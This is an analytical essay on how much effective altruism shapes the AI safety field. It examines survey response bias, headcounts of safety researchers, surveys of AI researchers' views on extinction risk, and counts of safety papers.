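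On the EA Forum, researchers behind a larger survey of the movement questioned how AE Studio had measured longtermism. AE Studio replied, in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that it had based its description of members as lukewarm mainly on the two questions in dispute. A simpler reason for caution is that AE Studio had steered alignment researchers, probably the members keenest on AI, towards its other survey.

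The researchers answered questions about AI instead. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing its development, yet most did not expect AGI within five years. The closest thing to a measure of longtermism in their results was a standard test of patience, a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Both groups were very patient, which AE Studio thought made sense for longtermists. But many people will wait for a larger payment without having any view about the far future.

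### How response rates distort the share

Even if AE Studio had asked the researchers whether they were effective altruists, its estimate of the share who were could have been badly wrong, because members of the movement are more likely to see a survey posted on the EA Forum and may be more willing to fill it in.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in a field are effective altruists. If 30% of them answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, the survey collects 90 replies from effective altruists and 70 from everyone else. Effective altruists would then make up 56% of respondents but only 30% of the field, and anyone who took the result at face value would wrongly conclude that they were the majority.

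If effective altruists make up a share p of the field and are r times as likely as others to answer a survey, their share of the replies is rp / (rp + 1 − p). With a true share of 30%, the survey would show 46% if they were twice as likely to answer and 68% if they were five times as likely. A larger survey with the same bias would be wrong by just as much, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of replies. If effective altruists were three times as likely to answer and made up half the replies, they would be a quarter of the field.

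Nobody knows the value of r for AI safety. AE Studio probably raised it by rewarding participants with a charitable donation, which appeals especially to people who joined a movement about giving. But effective altruists at AI companies who prefer to keep quiet about the label might skip a survey that asks about it, which would lower r.

### What the EA Survey can and cannot show

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, runs the EA Survey. The latest full survey, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Its researchers say they don't know how well it represents the movement, because nobody has a list of members, and they suspect that less committed people are less likely to answer.

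In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) found that 35% of respondents considered AI risks a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. About 70% rated each of these causes at or near the top. Respondents rated each cause separately and could give several the highest rating, so the 35% did not necessarily rank AI above everything else. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health dominated the early surveys, and AI has risen steadily to the same level.

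AI rates higher here than in AE Studio's survey, as one would expect if AE Studio's form for effective altruists left out the people who work on alignment. Pedersen and Moss also found that highly engaged members gave AI a higher priority than less engaged members did, and would devote more of EA's resources to longtermist causes (38.9% against 29.7%). A critic who mostly meets the movement's staff and organisers will therefore see a community more focused on AI than the membership as a whole.

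Members were divided over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good, though their average answer was neutral. Those who agreed tended to give AI a higher priority. One reader of the survey argued, much as Krueger does, that people who expect dangerous AI soon don't need longtermism to worry about it. The survey's researchers replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category when dividing up resources. This only partly supports a link between longtermism and concern about AI, because the category was called "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared a catastrophe in 2030 could have chosen it for that reason alone.

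The published results don't include the number of respondents who work on AI. About 29% gave full-time work on an impactful cause as their main way of doing good, and 18.5% named research as their main career strategy, but these people could be working on malaria or chicken welfare rather than AI.

The survey can't show what share of people working on AI safety are effective altruists. Around 1,850 people answered the questions about causes, and roughly 650 of them considered AI a top priority. If all of them worked full time on AI safety, they would equal almost 60% of the 1,100 full-time workers in the 2025 headcount by Stephen McAleese, who writes on the EA Forum. If one in ten did, the figure would be about 6%. The survey is consistent with both, and it leaves out an unknown number of effective altruists who work on AI safety but didn't take part. To calculate the share, someone would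 have to list the people who work on AI safety and ask them about EA.

### Routes into the field

Training programmes know a lot about the people who enter the field, but they mostly publish data on careers. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people who took one of its courses. BlueDot estimated that 18 of them worked on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 did so roughly full time by 2024. It surveyed them and also checked their online profiles, so the result doesn't depend entirely on who replied. Some of the 105 extra people would surely have entered the field anyway, since people who apply for a course on AI alignment are usually already interested in it. The figures show that a single course can bring a noticeable number of people into a small field, but not how many of them were effective altruists.

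MATS, the programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, is much harder to get into. It had about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). The application came closer to testing belief than identity. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants ranked risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ranking. The application also asked which AI safety courses and organisations applicants had been involved with, and for how long. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference.

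An applicant who shares the programme's view of the risks and already knows people in the field can do well on these measures without ever having identified with EA. Identifying with EA would not help an applicant who cares mainly about malaria. If the field's largest programmes select in this way, people in the field could hold quite similar beliefs even if few of them are effective altruists.

The surveys of MATS's former participants are less useful here. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, which reports on a 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment work, most commonly as a LessWrong post. That shows a connection with the rationalist community's website, but people also post there because other alignment researchers will read their work. Fewer than half of the alumni replied. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies, most of them from people employed at AI safety organisations, but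 MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Response rates in this area are often low or unreported. Of 17 training programmes that advertise their results, only two publish a response rate for the survey behind them.

Some other sources aren't samples of the field, though they look like it. 80,000 Hours ran what it called a census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, as a way to put people in touch with employers. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of them involved in longtermist work or interested in it, how they had first come across EA and rationalist ideas. It invited mostly people whom its staff or advisers knew. The answers are useful for learning how longtermists find the movement, but not for estimating how common longtermists are in AI safety, because the survey set out to reach longtermists in the first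 place.

The most direct evidence on affiliation comes from the smallest sample, eleven safety researchers interviewed some years ago by Nonlinear, an organisation that turns EA Forum posts into podcasts. All of them knew at least something about EA or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or both. The interviewer cautioned that they were not a random sample, and Nonlinear's contacts made it likely to find people from those communities.

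Their individual histories are more informative than the total. Stephen Casper joined an EA club at university and switched from biology to machine learning after reading *Superintelligence*, the route into AI safety that critics of the field usually describe. Vael Gates was interested in how the mind computes, which led to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Gates first encountered EA. Ondrej Bajgar read a popular blog article about AI, took a machine learning job at IBM and became worried at conferences by how little attention people paid to long-term effects. A survey that recorded only current EA membership would count Casper and Gates in the same way and would not show that Gates, unlike Casper, came to EA through AI research.

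### Counting the field

Calculating effective altruism's share of the field also requires an estimate of the field's total size. McAleese has made two, both in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time jobs as one full-time job. The 2022 estimate was about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. By 2025, as McAleese notes in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the estimate had risen to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work.

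McAleese built the 2025 figure by listing organisations, 70 technical and 49 non-technical in the corrected version, found through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. McAleese then estimated how many people at each organisation worked on safety, based on its website, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and described these estimates as intuitive guesses. Readers caught some errors, including a research group that was listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

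The increase since 2022 is partly real and partly the result of counting organisations that were previously missed. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising as more organisations were found. The reader calculated that if the same thing happened again, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's figure, or between 900 and 1,200. By one estimate, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's 2025 total for the whole field, though not all of them will stay in it.

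The biggest gap in the count is at universities. University groups account for roughly 130 of the technical researchers on the list, but a reader who works on technical safety in academia objected that many others do the same kind of research, some of them exclusively, without calling it AI safety. The reader suggested describing the figure as the number of people at AI safety organisations, and McAleese largely agreed. A language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary performance tests is left out, even though the definition of an FTE would count them as half a person.

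The numbers for companies also look low. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, counting only teams that worked on safety full time. A reader thought Google DeepMind's team alone had more than 40. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) gave a rough estimate that the people focused on safety at AI companies might all fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. That is small for such rich companies but well above McAleese's figures.

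The government staff on the two lists work mainly at specialised bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with 75 people, and the European AI Office, with 50. Neither list would include a safety specialist at a medical or aviation regulator. The technical list has one Chinese group, of ten people at Peking University. A few small Chinese policy organisations are also listed. The same academic reader recommended starting with Chinese research institutes when looking for people missing from the lists.

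Elsewhere the list is broad. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on AI's present effects on society than on catastrophe. McAleese also credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. That researcher was using a narrower definition of AI safety than one that would include AI Now.

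These gaps probably make EA's share of the field look larger than it is, so even a perfect survey of everyone on the list could exaggerate it. Organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations are the easiest to find, and EA-linked funders have supported many of them. The researchers McAleese missed are more likely to work in ordinary university departments and companies, where ties to EA are presumably weaker. McAleese also suspected in the comment that safety research in universities had grown faster than the number of people in new EA organisations.

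### People who drop the label

Some members of EA report that many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. One wrote on the movement's forum that the change was more like a tidal wave than a trend. Some local and university groups have adopted neutral names or become AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus to AI. The motives seem largely practical, because using the name and moral language of a small movement makes it harder for organisations to recruit widely and win political allies. The forum writer worried that people who stopped using the name would eventually stop asking whether AI safety was still the best way to do good.

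The change also affects people outside AI safety. One member who works on other causes said they got less out of the community in 2026 than in 2022, both professionally and socially, though they still wanted to use evidence and reason to do good.

These are impressions, and the EA Survey can't quantify them because its researchers could match only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents to 2024 respondents. The rest may have left the movement, ignored the survey or entered a different email address.

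If the impressions are right, the people dropping the EA label are disproportionately those who work on AI, so identity has become a worse measure of ties to EA in AI safety than in most other fields. Any fall in the share who identify with EA would still be partly real, because some newcomers never belonged to it. The writer who described the tidal wave had met several graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed unaware that anyone saw AI as an existential risk. A survey question about present identity would group these graduates with someone who ran an EA student group for three years and then stopped mentioning it.

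A better survey would ask whether people had ever identified with EA and how they are still involved in the movement. 80,000 Hours asked something close to the second question in its 2022 user survey, which let people rate their engagement on a scale instead of answering yes or no. People could choose "considerable engagement" if, for example, they had been to an EA conference and often used EA principles to make decisions about their career or donations. A safety researcher who no longer calls themselves an effective altruist could still fit that description.

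## Surveys of AI researchers in general

The surveys in the last section mostly reached people through EA's own websites and contacts. Other surveys find people through lists of published papers, so they also reach researchers who work on translation or computer vision and may never have met an effective altruist. These surveys don't count effective altruists, but they help us judge the test of belief. If ordinary AI researchers often share the fears of safety researchers, those fears are poor evidence that someone belongs to the movement.

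### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2024 results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 survey was larger, so AI Impacts can't be right when it describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

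In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for taking part, and 15% did. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, describes the other surveys as very similar, but the response rate in 2024 was probably lower. Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond that year. If that means at least 20,000, 1,580 replies would be a rate of about 7% or less.

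Each respondent estimates the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three randomly assigned versions of the question. One version gives "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Everyone also estimates the chance that advanced AI will have extremely bad effects, with extinction given as the example.

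*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in 2024 over half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, so the median must have been at least 10%. It also reports that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander does not specify which question wording produced the first figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore mean that concern had grown, or it could match the highest figure from the year before.

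The 2023 medians were 5% for two of the versions and 10% for the other. The order in which AI Impacts lists its results suggests that the 10% came from the question about losing control. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the mismatch shows that the numbers are rough, as Grace also says.

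The medians have been fairly stable over time. In 2016 the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and published results from 524 of them in 2021. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later paper from the same survey, gives a median of 2% for an outcome such as human extinction and 10% for one that was "on balance bad". About one respondent in nine saw no chance of a neutral or bad outcome. Many AI researchers therefore saw a small but real chance of catastrophe well before ChatGPT.

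The 72% figure is good evidence that researchers support safety work in the broad sense, but much weaker evidence that they share the priorities of the EA-funded part of the field. People who want more safety research may be thinking of unreliable medical software or biased hiring programs rather than extinction.

### Objections to the money, the wording and the sample

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, so its surveys count as EA-linked work under the funding test. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the funding affected the questions in the 2023 survey. The organisation's ties also go beyond funding, as in 2022 Grace tried out invitations that carried the names of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

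Grace replies that money for this sort of survey is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. A large part of the money also goes to respondents, to reduce bias. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' views on extinction risk vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts manipulated the results, but it doesn't address the milder worry that funders who care about extinction will pay for surveys about it, and that the headlines will then make it look like researchers' main concern.

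Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

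Neither objection shows that a better wording would have produced lower numbers. The question about "future AI advances" doesn't require anyone to assume that such a machine will exist. And when AI Impacts did suggest a mechanism, loss of control, the median seems to have gone up.

A separate experiment casts more doubt on the surveys. Karger and colleagues (2023) showed people examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace points out that only one study has found this effect, and argues that people who mean a tiny number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but an effect this large suggests that many people have no settled probability in mind until someone asks for one.

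The remaining objection is that 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not answer. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspects that busy senior people often do. Mitchell also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the two conferences devoted to AI ethics. Researchers there would presumably have been more concerned about present harms.

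Grace offers several checks on whether worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so these two gaps would bias the results in opposite directions.

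The best check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought about it "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% described the subject as a particular interest, which is a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI safety community. Even if all of them had given the highest estimates, removing them would shift the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was also 5%.

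So the 5% median in 2023 does not depend on large numbers of committed safety researchers having replied. The claim that over half of researchers see at least a 10% chance is less secure, because uneven response rates could inflate it, just as they could inflate a count of effective altruists. If people who gave such answers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about a third of the field. That would still be far more people than have ever worked on AI safety. But Grace ran these checks on the 2023 survey, and a lower response rate in 2024 would leave more room for this kind of bias.

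### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

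The UCL team's survey is a useful comparison with AI Impacts because the team has different sympathies. It criticises the AI safety field for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and it thinks AI Impacts was wrong to treat researchers as forecasters. Its final sample was 4,260 people with papers on a large preprint site.

The UCL researchers report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. Participants were not paid, and the analysis omits about a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace therefore considers the method weaker than that of AI Impacts. The UCL researchers acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

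The 3% also covers only existential risk. Another 4% were most worried about alignment and control, 2% about very advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1% about people losing their power to act. If no answer was counted twice, these five categories together make up about 12%, more than any single worry on the list but still a small minority.

The two surveys can both be accurate. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and who sees fake videos every day, might well name misinformation as the biggest worry. AI Impacts would record the belief in a substantial risk of extinction, and the UCL team would record the worry about misinformation.

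This also separates most researchers from effective altruists, who try to compare problems by the amount of harm at stake. Someone who did that would rank a 5% chance of extinction far above fake videos. Most AI researchers evidently don't reason this way, or don't take their own 5% very literally. They may share one of EA's beliefs about AI without sharing the reasoning that makes it a priority.

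O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three other surveys, which suggest that worry and enthusiasm often go together. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive and about 10% sceptical. The Pew Research Center found that AI experts were more optimistic than the public but that both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

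### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is much smaller, but it shows how concern varies with what people know about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Field grouped the respondents by the work they said they did. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

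Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, which also paid for the study, so they are not a sample of people who found the field independently. There were also very few of them, apparently only seven, since their average answers are all exact multiples of one seventh.

All respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the average rating was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought the risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves some attention and that it already gets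 too much.

Field then asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue goals such as self-preservation whatever their main purpose. The survey also covered scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them. Among respondents who knew this idea fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest.

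Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity did not significantly predict whether people thought researchers should be concerned at all. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

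Field also ran an experiment within the survey, giving each person one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the warnings had a clear effect on people's views. That is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and a few paragraphs convey much less than the full literature.

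### Researchers inside and outside AI companies

Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to attract investors or to get rules that suit them. Alexander, a blogger well known in the rationalist community, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that people who left the companies often warn about AI. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics.

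Other surveys support him. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability given for human extinction or disempowerment was at least 5% among both academics and industry researchers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that university and company researchers in the UCL survey were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. If anything, company researchers were less concerned. They were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and in Field's survey 36% of them wanted AGI as soon as possible, compared with 23% of academics.

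"Industry" covers any company with AI researchers, so these results can't show how the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI compare with academics. Alexander's individual examples are also weaker than he suggests. He describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as unaffiliated with any major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

The argument is quite effective against the theory of a corporate plot, but it doesn't show that the concern arose outside EA, because someone can be independent of a company and still be tied to the movement. Paul Christiano, one of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI to found a non-profit that is central to the network Transformer describes.

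### Scientists who reject the concern

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero. LeCun now runs an AI company, but many sceptics have no such commercial interest. Dietterich, for example, doubts that most people who answer these surveys do a careful analysis, and would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

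Field's respondents gave other reasons. One thought language models had no motives or objectives of their own. Another objected to predicting AGI by extending a line on a graph, since doing the same with Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would predict impossibly small transistors. A third accepted that AI might be catastrophic but expected slow damage to society, through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, rather than a rogue machine.

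Disagreement about AGI explains part of the difference. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to be worried about hype (10% against 2%). In the AAAI survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

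Those answers are now old. AI has advanced enormously since 2024, which makes doubts about what current methods can achieve much harder to sustain. The expectation of slow social damage holds up better, because more capable systems also make such damage more likely. Researchers' opinions may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold that view out of concern about jobs or misuse as well as extinction.

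Expert panels question the same people repeatedly, so they should be better at detecting such changes, but their results need careful reading. In one question for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, members predicted how their fellow panelists would describe AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose a scenario of "rapid" progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's report at first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after criticism. Predicting colleagues' answers is different from forecasting AI progress, and neither measures how worried anyone is.

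### From worrying to working on safety

Many AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe, but few of them work on preventing it. A person who tells AI Impacts that there is a 10% chance of extinction may work on making image recognition faster. Even the 10.3% with a particular interest in the effects of machines smarter than humans may do no research on the subject. These surveys therefore can't be used to fill the gaps in McAleese's headcount or to lower estimates of EA's share of the people in AI safety. They do show that many scientists outside the field are sympathetic to it.

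It is harder to tell whether their worry is independent of ideas that EA helped to spread. Some evidence suggests that it is, at least in part. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for that idea. About 80% of the academics knew at most the name of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser. This unfamiliarity suggests that few of the respondents learned their views by reading LessWrong extensively.

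But people can adopt an idea without adopting its vocabulary. Karanam, who read and sorted thousands of the UCL answers, thinks the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into the mainstream. By 2024 an AI researcher could have picked it up from a newspaper or a colleague. The AI Impacts survey may even have introduced it to some respondents. Those who had hardly ever thought about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5%, which is reassuring about who took part but also means that many of them were probably making up a number on the spot.

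The 2016 survey is the best evidence for independence. The median was already 5%, at a time when, as Grace notes, MIRI was much less famous and almost nobody had heard of AI Impacts. However, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for two years by then, and the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter on AI.

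## Counts of papers, authors and citations

Survey results depend on who chooses to respond. Publication counts avoid this problem because they don't require authors to take part. They also help test one version of the claim, that people with ties to EA write most AI safety papers.

Several teams have counted AI safety papers, with totals ranging from 80 to about 56,000, mainly because they searched different sources and defined safety differently. None of them recorded whether authors identified with EA or who paid for the research, so the counts can only narrow down EA's possible share.

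### How a publication count works

To count papers, researchers first need a rule for finding them. They can start with a few well-known papers and follow their references, search a database for keywords, or collect everything from chosen conferences or organisations. They then discard papers that don't belong and sort the rest by subject. Many also draw a network linking authors who have written a paper together. A citation network instead links each paper to the papers it cites.

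Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety, because the list included words like "testing" and "validation", which are common throughout machine learning. So they used a language model to judge from each title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic, which left 6,442 papers.

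These papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 had written only papers that matched safety terms alone. McAleese's 2025 headcount of technical safety staff was about 600. The gap is partly due to the 78% of authors who had just one paper in the collection. A student who helped with one paper on adversarial attacks counts as a safety author, as does someone who has worked on alignment for ten years. EA's share of safety authors could therefore be much smaller than its share of full-time safety staff, even if both figures are correct.

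### How far safety and ethics authors keep apart

Roytburg and Miller limited their network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If specialists had picked their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors.

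But 51% of the authors in the network were neither safety nor ethics specialists, because their papers had matched both sets of terms. The three percentages fit together only if every collaboration is between two people who are each classed as safety or ethics authors. The mixed authors must therefore have been left out of the calculation or assigned to one of the two groups. Either way, the 83.1% figure probably makes collaboration between the two fields look rarer than it is.

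Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, though, the top 1% still sat on 52.9%. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, and has little to do with safety or ethics. (Their abstract credits the links to "5% of papers", but the results rank authors.)

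Their evidence on distance is a bit stronger. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs in which both people worked on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined content instead, using a language model to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how directly each dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach (1.48% against 0.34%).

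The label "disengaged" sounds more hostile than it needs to. It applies even to a paper about blurry images that keeps to its subject and has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in hiring. The scores are also rather uncertain, because agreement in the human check was weak to moderate at first and improved only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers.

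Neither study provides much evidence about EA. The distance between AI safety and AI ethics in Roytburg and Miller's network doesn't show that AI safety is close to EA, because the network would look much the same if the two groups had simply trained in different subjects and attended different conferences.

### What the papers are about

*Whose Safety?* uses a much narrower definition, taken from AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. The definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model screened 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and a second pass confirmed 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213.

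Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability makes up 35%, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 19% and alignment training 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover the subjects closest to EA's fears about catastrophe, which are scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and control (limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do). Agent foundations, the abstract theory of rational agents long associated with MIRI, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (only six of 34) to under 1% in 2025.

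This is some evidence that EA's most distinctive worries do not dominate the academic conferences. The evidence is limited because the collection leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where researchers publish much of their work on scheming and control. People may also study interpretability because they fear a catastrophe.

In the same study, safety papers made up 3.7% of what the three ethics conferences published and 3.1% of what the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences published. On these numbers, safety researchers were not avoiding ethics conferences. The other seven published 97.1% of the safety papers because they are much larger, accounting for 97.5% of all the papers in the collection.

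A wider search finds a different mix of research. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They narrowed 2,783 results to 383. Of the eight groups of papers, the largest dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the second largest with poor monitoring of AI systems. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that addressed existential risk directly.

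The search terms explain some of this, since a search for "robust" will find many papers about noise. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth reported in *Whose Safety?*, and largely left out preprints and forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also dropped papers whose results applied only to one use of AI, which would exclude much of the research on safe medical software.

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic reported an earlier keyword search covering 1985 to 2019. They found that explainability, the effort to make a system's decisions understandable, drove most of the field's growth. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more technical safety papers than any other journal, and 929 papers listed fuzzy systems, an older branch of AI, as a keyword. Few readers of LessWrong would consider this work part of their field. Juric and colleagues also noted that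 MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work, so a count of papers would miss most of its output.

An appendix to *Whose Safety?* provides the clearest test of how much definitions matter by reclassifying papers from Roytburg and Miller's collection. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27.3% stayed in that category. Another 31.0% moved to a category for reliability and explanation, 32.1% to general machine learning and 9.6% to ethics. The two studies drew on many of the same conferences and agreed on 81.1% of ethics papers, so they differed mainly over what counts as safety.

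### Universities, companies and countries

The largest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO counted 11,829 English-language safety articles from American organisations between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Chinese organisations had 6,772 articles (12%), and German, British and Indian organisations had 4 to 5% each.

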